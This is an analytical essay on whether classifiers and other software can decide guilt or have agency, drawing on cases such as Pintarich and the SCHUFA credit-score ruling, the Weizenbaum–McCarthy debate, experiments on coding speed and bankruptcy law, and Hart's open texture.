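# Can a machine decide who is guilty, and does a classifier have any agency of its own?

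## The argument that the programmers decide, not the machine

Public bodies and companies use software to sort people into those who broke a rule and those who did not. A roadside camera marks a driver as speeding. In Michigan, a state computer system accused unemployment claimants of fraud. A common reply, the argument from programming, is that the machine decided nothing because its programmers had already fixed what would count as guilty. Ada Lovelace made an early version of this argument in 1843, when she wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computing engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. People who make the argument often add that the machine lacks agency, the capacity to act towards goals that are in some sense its own.

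Both claims depend on ordinary words with more than one meaning, and "guilty" is the first of them.

### Three senses of guilt

A person is factually guilty if they did the act, and morally guilty if they deserve blame for it. They are legally guilty if an authorised procedure, such as a trial, has found that they committed the offence. In a typical murder case the three coincide, so people seldom need separate words for them.

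An English perjury case shows the difference between them. In 1969 a man named Wright was tried for wounding another man in a Salford pub. The main prosecution witnesses, Linda Hudson, 17, and Elaine Taylor, 19, failed to identify him in court, and he was acquitted. At their own trial for perjury they admitted that this evidence was false but pleaded duress. A group of men, including one with a reputation for violence, had warned Hudson that they would cut her up if she told on Wright, and that man was sitting in the gallery on the day of the trial. The judge directed the jury that this could not amount to duress, because nobody could carry out the threat immediately in a courtroom with police present, and the jury convicted them. In *R v Hudson and Taylor* (1971), the Court of Appeal quashed both convictions. It held that the threats were no less compelling if the men could carry them out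 in the streets of Salford that night, and that the jury should have been allowed to decide whether the threats had overborne the two women's will.

Hudson and Taylor admitted what they had done in the witness box. They were legally guilty from May 1970 until March 1971 and not guilty afterwards, although what they had done had not changed. Whether they deserved blame is a separate question, which the appeal judges did not settle because the jury that convicted them never got to consider the duress. A jury that accepted the duress would have acquitted them even though they openly admitted the act.

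Lawyers and philosophers class duress as an excuse. In *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), the philosopher J. L. Austin contrasted excuses with justifications. Someone who offers a justification accepts responsibility but denies that the act was bad, while someone who offers an excuse admits that the act was bad but denies some or all responsibility for it. According to the encyclopedia article *Excuse*, a valid excuse removes the blame, but the act is still wrong. Courts have explained in different ways how duress can remove blame when the accused still did the act. The English judges of 1971 wrote of a will so overborne that the offence was no longer the voluntary act of the accused. In *Dixon v. United States* (2006), the U.S. Supreme Court took the view that duress normally contradicts no element of the offence, not even the guilty mind, but still prevents a conclusion of guilt.

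Legal guilt can also exceed moral guilt. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) guidance *Defences* (2018) lists murder among the few crimes to which duress is no defence in English law. Someone who kills because a gang has credibly threatened his children is therefore legally guilty of murder, whatever anyone thinks he deserves.

The legal philosopher Herbert Morris, in *Guilt*, points to a peculiarity of legal guilt that matters for machines. A verdict is an act rather than a statement of fact. It is valid or invalid, not true or false, and a valid one makes the person guilty before the law. Morality has nothing like this, because nobody becomes morally guilty merely through somebody's judging them so. Yet a verdict also presupposes that there were facts to get right, and for that reason jurors must look at evidence and may not toss a coin. (Morris's name for those facts, "factual legal guilt",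 covers more than the deed: it normally takes in a guilty mind and a fair opportunity to have acted otherwise. Factual guilt in the narrow sense is the deed alone.)

In this report, a finding is a conclusion that a person did or did not do something, whoever or whatever reaches it. A verdict is a finding by someone with the authority to make it binding.

### Classifiers and the speed camera

Much of the software that produces findings about people consists of classifiers, which are procedures that take a description of a case and return one of a fixed set of labels, such as "fraud" or "no fraud". A criterion is the condition a case must meet to receive a given label. Criminal verdicts are also all-or-nothing. Talia Fisher observes in *Half the Guilt* that a court pronounces the defendant "guilty" or "not guilty" and cannot pronounce anyone "probably guilty", however uncertain the evidence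 leaves it.

A speed camera is about the simplest classifier applied to human conduct. It measures the speed *v* of a passing car and compares it with a limit, *L*. If *v* > *L*, it returns "over the limit"; otherwise it returns "not over the limit". If *L* is 50 km/h, a car at 63 gets the first label and a car at 49 gets the second. No other fact about the car, the driver or the road can change the result.

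Suppose that the driver at 63 was fleeing from armed men. The name for this in English law is duress of circumstances. The CPS guidance cites *R v Conway*, in which the Court of Appeal accepted it as a possible defence to reckless driving if the driver had to drive as he did to avoid death or serious injury. The camera's label is still correct, because the car was over the limit, but it bears only on factual guilt and not on whether the driver had an excuse.

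A designer could add a second input for "acted under duress", but somebody would have to fill it in. In *Iudicium ex Machinae*, Thomsen (2020) defends automated sentencing in principle but concedes that a human judge has to establish whether a case contains mitigating circumstances. The software can then give them a definite role in the sentence. What a classifier can take into account depends on both its criteria and the description it receives.

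The camera is a rule-encoded classifier: people wrote its criterion as an explicit condition in code. A benefits agency's program with dozens of conditions about dates, earnings and employers would be the same kind of classifier. For a learned classifier, developers collect labelled examples, and a fitting procedure adjusts a model until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. In Thomsen's example, a learning algorithm given data on many past wet and dry days can pick out the measurements that go with rain and predict the next wet day, without anyone specifying how the measurements and the rain are connected. Such a model often returns a score, say 0.83 for "fraud", instead of a label. Somebody then has to choose a threshold, the score above which the output counts as a positive finding.

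A language model is a system trained to continue text. Unlike a rule-encoded classifier, it has no criteria that someone wrote out as conditions, and unlike an ordinary learned classifier, it does not need training cases labelled "guilty" or "not guilty". A user can describe a case in plain prose, state the question and the possible answers in the same request, and receive a finding with reasons.

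### The argument in numbered premises

In these terms the argument from programming runs as follows.

1. A machine sorts people by criteria.
2. Programmers set those criteria.
3. A system whose criteria others set does not itself choose.
4. To decide guilt is to choose.

Therefore the machine does not decide guilt, and it has no agency of its own.

A speed camera shows the appeal of this argument. It sorts drivers by a limit that people chose, and it seems absurd to say that the camera itself makes a choice. If anyone decided that 63 was too fast, it was the people who set the limit at 50.

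The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Hew (2015) makes a similar argument in *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*, starting with a device even simpler than the camera, a mousetrap. Its rule is that if the pressure on the trigger exceeds a threshold, the trap closes. Nobody praises or blames a mousetrap, and Hew explains this by saying that humans outside it supplied all of its rules. He turns this into a general test, which traces a system's rules back to whatever supplied them and, if that was another machine, traces that machine's rules back in the same way. If every such chain ends, after finitely many steps, in humans outside all of the systems traced, then the original system is not a moral agent, and those humans are responsible for what it does. The test does not rule out an adult in her right mind, because she supplies some of her own rules.

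Hew also applies the test to machine learning. A learning system modifies the program that turns its inputs into outputs, but the part that makes those changes stays as its programmer wrote it, so its outputs still trace back to a human. However, Hew's conclusion is about praise and blame, while premise 3 is about choice, so anyone who uses his test to support premise 3 has to add that whatever cannot earn praise or blame cannot choose.

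### Keeping "set" and "choose" fixed

The first conclusion, that the machine does not decide guilt, follows from the four premises, provided that "others set its criteria" and "it chooses" keep the same meaning throughout. Premises 1 and 2 together imply that others set the machine's criteria. By premise 3, nothing whose criteria are set by others chooses, so the machine does not choose. By premise 4, anything that decides guilt chooses, so the machine does not decide guilt.

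Of the two words, "set" is the easier to use inconsistently. The authority that picked 50 as the limit set the camera's criterion, and so, in a lesser way, did the technician who typed 50 into the device. Both stated the condition that the camera applies. The developers of a learned classifier may never state such a condition. They choose the examples, the type of model, the fitting procedure and perhaps the threshold, and the fitting produces the criteria. One can call this setting the criteria, as Hew in effect does when he counts the mechanisms that supply the rules along with the rules themselves, but this is a wider sense of the word. Suppose someone defends premise 2 in the wide sense (the developers arranged everything that produced the criteria) and premise 3 in the narrow sense (a device that carries out a condition somebody else stated makes no choice). Each premise may then look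 reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the two premises are about different classes of systems. To repair the argument, its defender must either show that developers do state the criteria of learned systems or defend premise 3 in the wide sense.

"Choose" has a thin sense and a thick one. In the thin sense, a system chooses when it outputs one of several possible labels depending on the case. In the thick sense, it chooses when it weighs considerations and reaches a judgement that no prior rule dictated. Premise 4 is nearly a truism in the thin sense, since deciding guilt requires at least picking a verdict. But premise 3 is false in that sense, because the camera returns "over the limit" for one car and "not over the limit" for the next, even though others set its criterion. The defender must therefore use the thick sense in premise 3 and keep it in premise 4, which then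 makes the much stronger claim that deciding guilt always takes thick judgement. That claim needs its own defence, which may differ for each sense of guilt, since deciding whether a car was over the limit does not obviously take the same sort of thinking as deciding whether Linda Hudson deserved blame for lying.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist, used "deciding" and "choosing" the other way round in a 1976 book, which the Social Science Research Council (SSRC) summarises on its page *Computer Power and Human Reason*. For him, deciding is a computational activity that people can eventually program, while choice comes from judgement, which can take in emotions and compare unlike things without first turning them into numbers. On that usage, premise 4 is false by definition, since a machine can decide without choosing anything. Weizenbaum still held that people should never let computers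 make important decisions, because computers will always lack compassion and wisdom. That objection would apply even if a machine had written its own criteria.

### The missing premise about agency

The second conclusion does not follow at all as the argument stands. None of the four premises mentions agency, so no amount of care with "set" and "choose" will produce a result about it. The argument needs a further premise:

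5. Agency requires choosing one's own criteria.

With premise 5 added, the conclusion follows. If the machine does not choose, then it does not choose its criteria, and so it lacks agency. But premises 4 and 5 concern different choices. Premise 4 is about choosing between "guilty" and "not guilty", while premise 5 is about choosing the standard that separates them, and someone can choose between the labels without having chosen the standard. A defender who shows only that the machine does not choose between the labels has shown nothing about whether it chooses the standard, so premise 3 has to cover both kinds of choice.

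Premise 5 is also a substantive claim, and several accounts of agency don't assume it. Hew himself, following engineering usage, counts anything that closes a loop from sensors to effectors without human intervention as an "intelligent agent", which includes mousetraps and thermostats. He denies them only moral agency. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) quotes a more demanding definition from the philosopher Kenneth Himma, on which a moral agent is an agent that can make free choices, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand and apply moral rules correctly in the standard cases. Himma lists being an agent and making free choices as separate conditions, which would be unnecessary if the first already included the second, so his wording at least leaves room for an agent that makes no free choices. His definition also doesn't require a moral agent to have made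 the rules it understands and applies.

*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) ties agency to responsiveness to reasons, the capacity to recognise reasons and to act differently when the reasons differ. A machine's behaviour must be explainable by reasons that the machine itself can give, even if it also has a mechanical explanation. The machine does not need emotions, and the origin of its criteria does not matter. A speed camera, which fails premise 5, also fails this test because it can give no reasons for anything. But a machine that can give reasons for its findings while applying criteria it did not choose can pass this test and still fail premise 5.

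## What counts as a decision

Premise 4 of the argument from programming is that to decide guilt is to choose. Whether that is true depends on which of three things "decide" means. A person or a device selects when it produces one of several possible outputs, as the speed camera does when it labels a car "over the limit". A person concludes when she makes up her mind, as a juror does when she privately comes to think that the defendant did it, even though nothing has yet happened to the defendant. An act settles a matter when it determines the outcome for the affected person, for example by making him liable for a fine or denying him a loan.

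A magistrate who convicts a speeding driver does all three at once, so in ordinary life nobody needs to distinguish them. Software can separate them. If an office automatically posts a fine to every driver a camera labels "over the limit", the fine may settle what a driver owes before any person has considered the case.

Selecting is choosing only in the thin sense, and premise 3 is false in that sense. A defender of the argument therefore needs "decide" to mean concluding or settling. Two courts have ruled on what a decision requires, one in a dispute about interest on unpaid tax and the other about a credit score. Neither case involved a finding of guilt, but in both someone denied that a computer's output was a decision.

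### A letter that the officer had not read

Joseph Pintarich filed his Australian tax returns for 2010 to 2013 late. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) billed him $1,156,787.72, made up of about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the ATO to cancel all of the interest. By statute, an officer may cancel a late payer's interest only on certain grounds, such as that the taxpayer did not cause the delay and took reasonable steps to limit its effects, or that special circumstances make cancellation fair and reasonable. An officer who considers such a request is therefore judging something close to an excuse.

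The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart. Pintarich told him by telephone about a long divorce and the trouble it had caused with his property. According to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the two men had different understandings of what they had agreed. Pintarich remembered hearing that if he could pay by February 2015 it would "all be over and done with", and he asked for this in writing to take to his bank. Celantano wrote in his note that he required the tax in full while the ATO considered the interest.

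Celantano then typed some details into a program that had hundreds of letter templates. The letter went out from another location, and he did not read it first. In it, the ATO agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and called this a "payout figure" that included interest. Celantano could not later explain why the letter contained the sentence about interest. Pintarich's bank relied on the letter when it lent him the money, and he paid on the last permitted day. If the letter meant what it appeared to mean, the ATO had given up about $318,000.

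The ATO, however, treated the request as still open. It refused most of it in 2015, and in May 2016 it cancelled part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the ATO had already used its power to cancel the interest when it sent the letter, and could not use it again. The court therefore had to determine whether anyone had decided, in December 2014, to cancel the interest.

Two of the three appeal judges, Moshinsky and Derrington, held that nobody had decided to cancel the interest. They accepted Pintarich's reading of the letter as the natural one. But in their view, a decision to cancel interest needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it, and here there was only the outward act. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed that he had no authority to cancel more than $75,000, and nobody else had looked at the request.

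The judges took this two-part test from an earlier refugee case, *Semunigus*. In that case nobody doubted that the tribunal member had reached a conclusion, and the dispute was over whether he had made it final by signing his decision and handing it to the registry staff. So the judges in *Semunigus* never had to say what follows when there is an outward act but no conclusion. Moshinsky and Derrington acknowledged this difference but saw no reason not to apply the test, although they accepted that it might not suit every issue.

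The third judge, Kerr, dissented. He agreed that decisions generally involve a mental process, but he did not think a description of the usual case should settle an unusual one. A court's order is a decision even if it fails to express what the judge intended, and courts have a "slip rule" for correcting such mistakes. Kerr compared Celantano to an official who dictates a letter, gets back a version with errors, and signs and sends it without checking. He also relied on a case about two organisations that applied to hold polo tournaments on the same beach at the same time. The court there held that by granting one application, the shire had also decided to refuse the other, even if nobody had thought about the refusal. Moshinsky and Derrington replied that those facts were peculiar, since granting either application necessarily meant rejecting the other.

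Kerr's test was whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the outward act as a decision. An official-looking paper can fail this test. A dog catcher who sends somebody a tax demand has not made a decision about that person's tax. But Celantano had authority over the request, had it in front of him and meant to send a letter about what he and Pintarich had discussed. Kerr reasoned that if the ATO could disown the letter by pointing to what its officer had privately been thinking, people could not rely on anything an agency sent them.

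Kerr also thought the expectation of a human mental process behind each decision was quickly becoming outdated, because Australian departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. His colleagues thought a mishap like Pintarich's was unlikely to happen very often. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018, which left their ruling in place. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, agreed with Kerr's forecast. She cited a 2017 list of 29 legislative provisions across 11 federal agencies that expressly authorised computers to make decisions on behalf of the responsible officer.

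Legislation can avoid the difficulty. Under section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011, which Kerr mentioned, a decision made by a computer program counts as the agency's own, so the output can settle a matter without implying that anybody reached a conclusion. Where no such provision exists, requiring a mental process could have strange results. Pintarich lost a benefit because of that requirement. On the same reasoning, a person whom an automated system had accused of fraud might struggle to identify a decision she could challenge.

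The majority's test may look like support for the argument from programming, but it gives a different reason for the same answer. On that test the letter program decided nothing because no officer had reached a conclusion, and it does not matter who wrote the template. Suppose that a superior had told Celantano to refuse every request from a taxpayer who was more than a year late, and that he had checked Pintarich's dates and refused. He would have gone through a mental process and reached a conclusion, although somebody else had set the criterion. (The refusal might have been unlawful because it left no room for discretion, but that is another matter.)

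If deciding means concluding, premise 4 is false, because a person can reach a conclusion just by comparing a number with a limit. Someone could still argue that machines cannot conclude because they have no minds, but that would be a new argument, and it would make premises 2 and 3 unnecessary. *Pintarich* is little help with that argument, because the judges asked whether an officer had reached a conclusion and never considered whether software could, and the letter program had assessed nothing about the interest.

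### A credit score that counted as a decision

In the European case, a lender refused a loan to a woman called OQ in the court papers after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. SCHUFA gives its clients scores that estimate how likely a person is to behave in a certain way, such as repaying a loan. It calculates them on the assumption that the person will behave like others who share her characteristics, so a score is a prediction and not a finding about anything she has done.

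OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the EU's highest court.

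The question concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

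In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when a lender draws strongly on that score. The GDPR does not define "decision", but Article 22 covers acts that significantly affect a person as well as acts with legal effects, and a recital gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The judges concluded that the word was broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that the scoring by SCHUFA, a credit agency, was automated profiling. To assess the effect on OQ, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is too low.

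They supported this reading by considering the consequences of the narrower one, on which the score is only a preparatory step and the bank's refusal is the decision. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about her. On the narrower reading, OQ could not demand this from SCHUFA, which knew how the score came about, because SCHUFA would have made no decision. At best she could demand it from the bank, which generally would not have it. The scoring would also escape the restrictions of Article 22, although it had all but determined the result.

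On the judges' reading, SCHUFA may produce such scores only under one of the exceptions, and with safeguards that include the rights to human intervention and to contest the result. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law met the conditions for an exception, since it regulated the use of scores but not their production. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU court ruled that a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles by which an automated process actually used her data, and that a mathematical formula alone is not enough.

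People who make the argument from programming say that the decision lay with those who set the criteria beforehand. SCHUFA made a similar argument in its defence, but said that the decision lay with those who acted on the output afterwards. The EU judges instead asked how far that later human act depended on the output.

On their approach, whether producing a score counts as a decision depends on how people use the score, which is odd but defensible. Suppose software gives someone a fraud score of 0.83, which is above a benefits agency's threshold. If the staff stop payments to nearly everyone above the threshold, then producing the score has in practice settled the matter, whoever signs the letter. If they use the score only to choose whom to interview, and clear most of the people they interview, then producing it is much less plausibly a decision, even though the software and the number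 are the same. If deciding means settling, premise 4 is again false, because a score can settle a matter although nobody has weighed anything in the thick sense of choosing.

It doesn't follow that SCHUFA's software was the decision-maker, because the duties under Article 22 fall on SCHUFA as a company. Official authority to give a verdict is a separate matter.

### One word in two statutes

A score that no person had thought about would fail the test in *Pintarich*, but the EU judges never asked whether anyone at SCHUFA had reached a conclusion about OQ. The two rulings do not conflict, because the courts were reading different statutes for different purposes. The Australian judges had to say when an agency has used up a power that the law gives to officials, and both sides agreed that using this power required a decision. The EU judges had to say when a person is protected against automated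 processing. They could hardly have required a human mental process, because Article 22 applies only to decisions based *solely* on automated processing and would then have applied to nothing.

The two rulings show that careful speakers use "decision" both for something that requires a conclusion in someone's mind and for something that does not. A defender of the argument from programming therefore cannot treat premise 4 as obvious from the meaning of the word. But neither ruling settles what deciding is. A philosopher who believes that deciding takes a mind can reply that the EU's legislators used the word loosely, and one who disagrees can reply that the Australian statute was about officials.

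### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

The defender may answer that deciding guilt takes judgement, which is more than reaching a conclusion or producing an effect. Joseph Weizenbaum's contrast between deciding, which can be programmed, and choosing, which takes judgement, seems to supply the distinction this answer needs. People usually quote the contrast from summaries such as the SSRC's, but Weizenbaum makes a different argument in the passages he himself quoted when defending *Computer Power and Human Reason*.

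John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, had taken one of the main points of Weizenbaum's book to be that computers cannot reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) quoted page 210 of the book, where he had written that he saw no way to set a limit on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. He also denied that our present ignorance could show anything to be impossible for computers. He argued that a computer gets its knowledge from its own experience of the world, which must differ from a human being's, so its intelligence will always be alien to ours in a certain range of human affairs.

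Weizenbaum gave psychotherapy as an example of a task that computers should not do, however well they might do it. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects, and he doubted that anything with this effect deserved to be called a cure. A similar objection to machine verdicts would concern how being judged by a machine affects people. Someone could make that objection and still accept that the machine had made a decision.

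Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, condensed the book into a short argument in his *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In Buchanan's summary, Weizenbaum argues that we should not cause people to be treated as less than whole persons. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore any part of human experience that language cannot describe, so we should not give them tasks that require understanding and empathy. Buchanan found the first premise hard to apply, since we sometimes want to treat people as anonymous, as in voting. In a speeding case, a driver with no excuse may be content for the court to treat him exactly like everyone else who drove at 63, but the driver who was fleeing from armed men needs someone to look at more than his speed.

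Buchanan preferred to ask how a program could give the person in charge enough information to accept responsibility for its output. By that standard, Celantano had too little information to accept responsibility for his letter, which he had not seen. So did any bank that received a score from SCHUFA without knowing how SCHUFA had reached it.

In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) countered the argument from upbringing with the example of people who cannot see, hear or speak but still arrive at views of the world surprisingly similar to everyone else's. The example shows that someone can lack much ordinary experience and still understand other people. It is weaker as evidence about computers, because a deaf and blind child still has a human body, human needs, and parents and teachers who share them.

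Ten years later, in *Reply to Weizenbaum*, McCarthy (1986) went further. He did not rule out that we would eventually understand people well enough to put that understanding into a program, or that a program could learn by experiment how people work and come to know more about them than they know themselves. He called both this view and Weizenbaum's view that it would never happen "just an opinion", and compared the dispute to one about whether humanity will ever travel to other galaxies.

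McCarthy is often reported to have asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. The question does not appear in his replies of 1976 and 1986, although his stated views suggest the answer "nothing, in the long run". It is useful whoever asked it first, because to answer it, people who believe in judgement have to say what judgement contains. On Buchanan's reconstruction, Weizenbaum could answer that a judge knows things from having lived that nobody can put into words. But a learned classifier or a language model may acquire something that nobody told it, so the word "tell" is narrow. Whether what it acquires includes what a judge knows depends on the particular system, and neither man could settle that in advance.

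### Whether the contrast explains anything

The distinction between calculation and judgement explains something only if we can tell the two apart without knowing whether a person or a machine did the work. Otherwise, saying that machines calculate and people judge only restates which of them is the machine.

The ATO's file on Pintarich contains an example of both calculation and judgement. Working out the interest due by 30 January is calculation, even if an officer does it by hand. Deciding whether a bitter divorce makes it fair and reasonable to waive that interest looks like judgement. The statute gives no formula for weighing a divorce against a sum of money, so the officer has to compare unlike things. Weizenbaum's contrast is real here, but it is between two tasks, and the same officer may do both in one morning. Showing that a machine can do only the first takes a further reason.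 Weizenbaum's reason was the computer's alien upbringing, and the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith has since given a fuller account of what judgement requires. Those reasons need testing. The word "judgement" adds nothing to them, and neither depends on who set the machine's criteria.

It is also unclear how much of this kind of judgement people want from a court. According to the essay *Judging Computation*, Weizenbaum contrasted scientific knowing with judgement and quoted Karl Pearson's 1892 demand that the scientist strive for "self elimination in his judgments". He remarked that very few of the scientists he knew would disagree with Pearson. Many lawyers have a similar ideal for judges. The law review article *Can Should Computers Replace Judges* opens by asking whether we can have the rule of law rather than the rule of persons, meaning that the law can determine a result even when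 the judge would prefer another. It adds that judges are very good at rationalising the results they reach.

When the law dictates the result, a judge who follows it still decides the case, but she does not choose in the thick sense, so premise 4 is false of her. Premise 4 may well be true when the law does not dictate the result, but then the outcome depends partly on which judge the defendant gets.

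## Criteria written by programmers

Premise 2 of the argument from programming is that programmers set a machine's criteria. It seems most plausible for rule-encoded classifiers, because people typed in every condition that such a program applies. But legislatures rarely pass laws in a form that a computer can run, so programmers have to add something. If they add a great deal, or add it without noticing, then "set" can mean very different things.

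### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti measured how much programmers add when they turn one of the simplest laws, the speed limit, into code. Hartzog was a law professor, and the other three taught at West Point, the US military academy. For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), they took the speeds a Toyota Prius recorded during an hour-long commute and paired them with a realistic set of speed limits for the route. They gave both to 52 third-year computer science students at West Point. Each student worked alone and had two weeks to write a program that counted the violations and issued mock tickets.

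The programmers did not all have the same instructions. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) quotes the paper on this point. The first group had to implement "the letter of the law". Others also received a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and an attorney had checked, and the researchers explained it aloud to the third group. (The quoted sentence about the second group seems to have lost some words. That group may have had a different task, such as following the intent of the law, since Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) describes a choice between the letter of the law, which punishes every violation, and its intent, which tolerates small ones.)

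Every program used the same speeds and limits, but the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a Practical Ethics blog post on the experiment. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that, at the upper end, a typical driver could have received more than 500 tickets in one hour, on a route where at most two police cars were stationed on any day.

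The programmers agreed on which speed readings were over the limit but disagreed about how to turn those readings into tickets. The law punishes offences, while each reading records only the speed at one moment. If the sensor takes one reading per second, a driver who stays over the limit for a minute produces 60 readings. The programmers had to choose whether that was one offence or 60, and whether a longer violation was worse. They also had to choose how far over the limit a driver could go before getting a ticket.

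Depending on these choices, programs that enforce the same speed limit can issue different numbers of tickets for the same readings. For example, seven consecutive readings on a road with a limit of 50 km/h might be 49, 52, 53, 49, 51, 56 and 48. A program that issues a ticket for every reading above the limit issues four. A program that treats each unbroken run of such readings as one offence issues two. If it also ignores anything up to 5 km/h over the limit, it issues one ticket, for the reading of 56. With a margin of 10 km/h, it issues none.

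The speed limit alone doesn't determine which program is right, because lawmakers wrote it for police officers, who measure a car once and usually let small excesses go. Some leniency also seems necessary, because on hilly ground the test car went over the limit even with its cruise control set exactly at it, and a strict program would have punished a driver who was doing her best to comply. According to Robohub, all but one of the programmers said they would not want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, and the exception would agree if she could build in an exemption for herself.

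The programmers were students without legal training, and no police force would adopt the first program a student handed in. The researchers recommended a careful specification and thorough testing. A specification could require one ticket per unbroken run, with a margin of 5 km/h, but then its writer would be making the choice instead of the programmer, because the legislature has not made it.

For rule-encoded classifiers, premise 2 is true in the narrow sense, since people did state the conditions. The programmers here wrote much of the standard themselves, whereas the argument's defenders tend to imagine programmers only passing on a standard from the law.

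### When programmers misread the law

The programmers in the speeding experiment could see that they had choices to make, but participants in another experiment thought they were copying the law when they were changing it. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked 15 teams to turn part of the United States Bankruptcy Code into a program that asks users about their debts and predicts whether the law applies to them. Five teams consisted of one computer scientist, four of two computer scientists, and six of a computer scientist and a law student.

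The excerpt lists debts that bankruptcy does not cancel, including debts arising from fraud or embezzlement, family support payments, and money owed for education, unless repaying the education debt would cause "undue hardship". The researchers chose this text because part of it is clear and part is vague. Courts agree that a judge must consider each debt separately, so someone may still owe child support after bankruptcy has cancelled her medical bills. They disagree about what "undue hardship" means. Most federal appeals courts require the debtor to prove three things: that repayment would leave her below a minimal standard of living, that this is likely to last for much of the repayment period, and that she has tried in good faith to repay. Two others use a more lenient test that considers all the circumstances.

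Most of the programs gave incorrect legal advice, and most applied too harsh a standard. Having a law student on the team did not prevent these errors. The errors also went beyond the statute's vague phrase. When the researchers tested the clear part of the statute with imaginary borrowers who had several kinds of debt, some programs gave wrong answers.

The study also recorded how the errors arose. The computer scientists spent a median of about 7 minutes researching the law online, compared with about 31 for the law students, and one computer scientist remarked that the task seemed "very simple". One participant searched for the word "dependents" and found an explanation from tax law, without realising that bankruptcy law defines the term differently. Several teams read the statute as allowing a fraudster to escape his debts by taking out a student loan. A member of one of these teams said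 this didn't seem right, but it seemed to be how the text read. The participants did not notice the errors in their finished programs.

The participants were students or recent graduates who took about three hours on average, and only six teams included anyone with legal training. Escher and colleagues compare these conditions to those at small nonprofits and legal hackathons, and they warn against applying the results to companies with large budgets and years of experience. The study therefore gives no error rate for professional software, but similar mistakes occur in government systems. Escher and colleagues cite a Colorado benefits system that asked people applying for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a word that appeared nowhere in the law or official guidance.

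A programmer can set a criterion without choosing it over the alternatives. The participant who used the tax definition stated a condition that her program would have applied to everyone. But she had never compared that definition with the one in bankruptcy law, because she didn't know there were two.

### Open texture

Some of these gaps would remain even if programmers knew the law perfectly, for a reason the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. An ordinary car is clearly a vehicle, but it is less clear whether the rule covers a child's electric toy car. Hart used the term "open texture" for the way general words have clear cases and also borderline cases, where the word's meaning does not settle whether it applies.

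More careful drafting can shrink the fringe but not remove it. Hart's reasons were that lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not fully worked out what they want. The people who banned vehicles wanted a quiet park, but they had never had to weigh some of that quiet against children's enjoyment until somebody turned up with a toy car. Hart concluded that in such cases a court has to choose, and that its choice partly makes the law. The worry is much older than Hart. Hartzog and colleagues quote Plato's claim in the *Statesman* that no law can lay down precisely what is best for everybody at all times.

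A court can wait until a case arrives to decide whether a toy car is a vehicle, but a program's rules have to be written in advance. If the programmer's list of vehicles contains cars, lorries and motorcycles, the program will return "not a vehicle" for the toy car, even if nobody who worked on it thought about toys. A rule-encoded classifier leaves no cases undecided, because it returns some label for every input. The law keeps its open texture, but the program settles the borderline cases anyway, some because a person considered them and others by default.

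The number in a speed limit has almost no open texture, which makes the spread in the first experiment more striking. The uncertainty was in the word "violation" and in exceptions the number leaves out, such as the one for a driver fleeing armed men. Hartzog and colleagues object that the designers of an automated system must make all such allowances before the case occurs.

### D'Amato's proposal and Smith's reply

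In *Can Should Computers Replace Judges* (1977), Anthony D'Amato, a law professor at Northwestern University, assumed that legal theory had made the law completely determinable, so that existing law dictated a result even in the hardest cases. He also assumed that a computer would eliminate discretion and give the same answer whenever it received the same facts. Then he asked what people would lose if it replaced the judge.

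D'Amato described how such a system might work. A team of legal researchers reads all the reported cases in a jurisdiction and records the facts that mattered to each court, along with +1 if the plaintiff won and -1 if the defendant won. A statistical method called multiple regression then finds the weights for those facts that best fit the past results. In the simplest version, a new case gets the score

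*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ,

where each *x* is 1 if a certain fact is present and 0 if it is not, and each *w* is the weight of that fact. A positive score means that the plaintiff wins and a negative score that the defendant wins. A score near zero means that the law is closely divided, and D'Amato suggested that a higher court could review any case between -0.05 and 0.05. The researchers would then add its ruling to the data.

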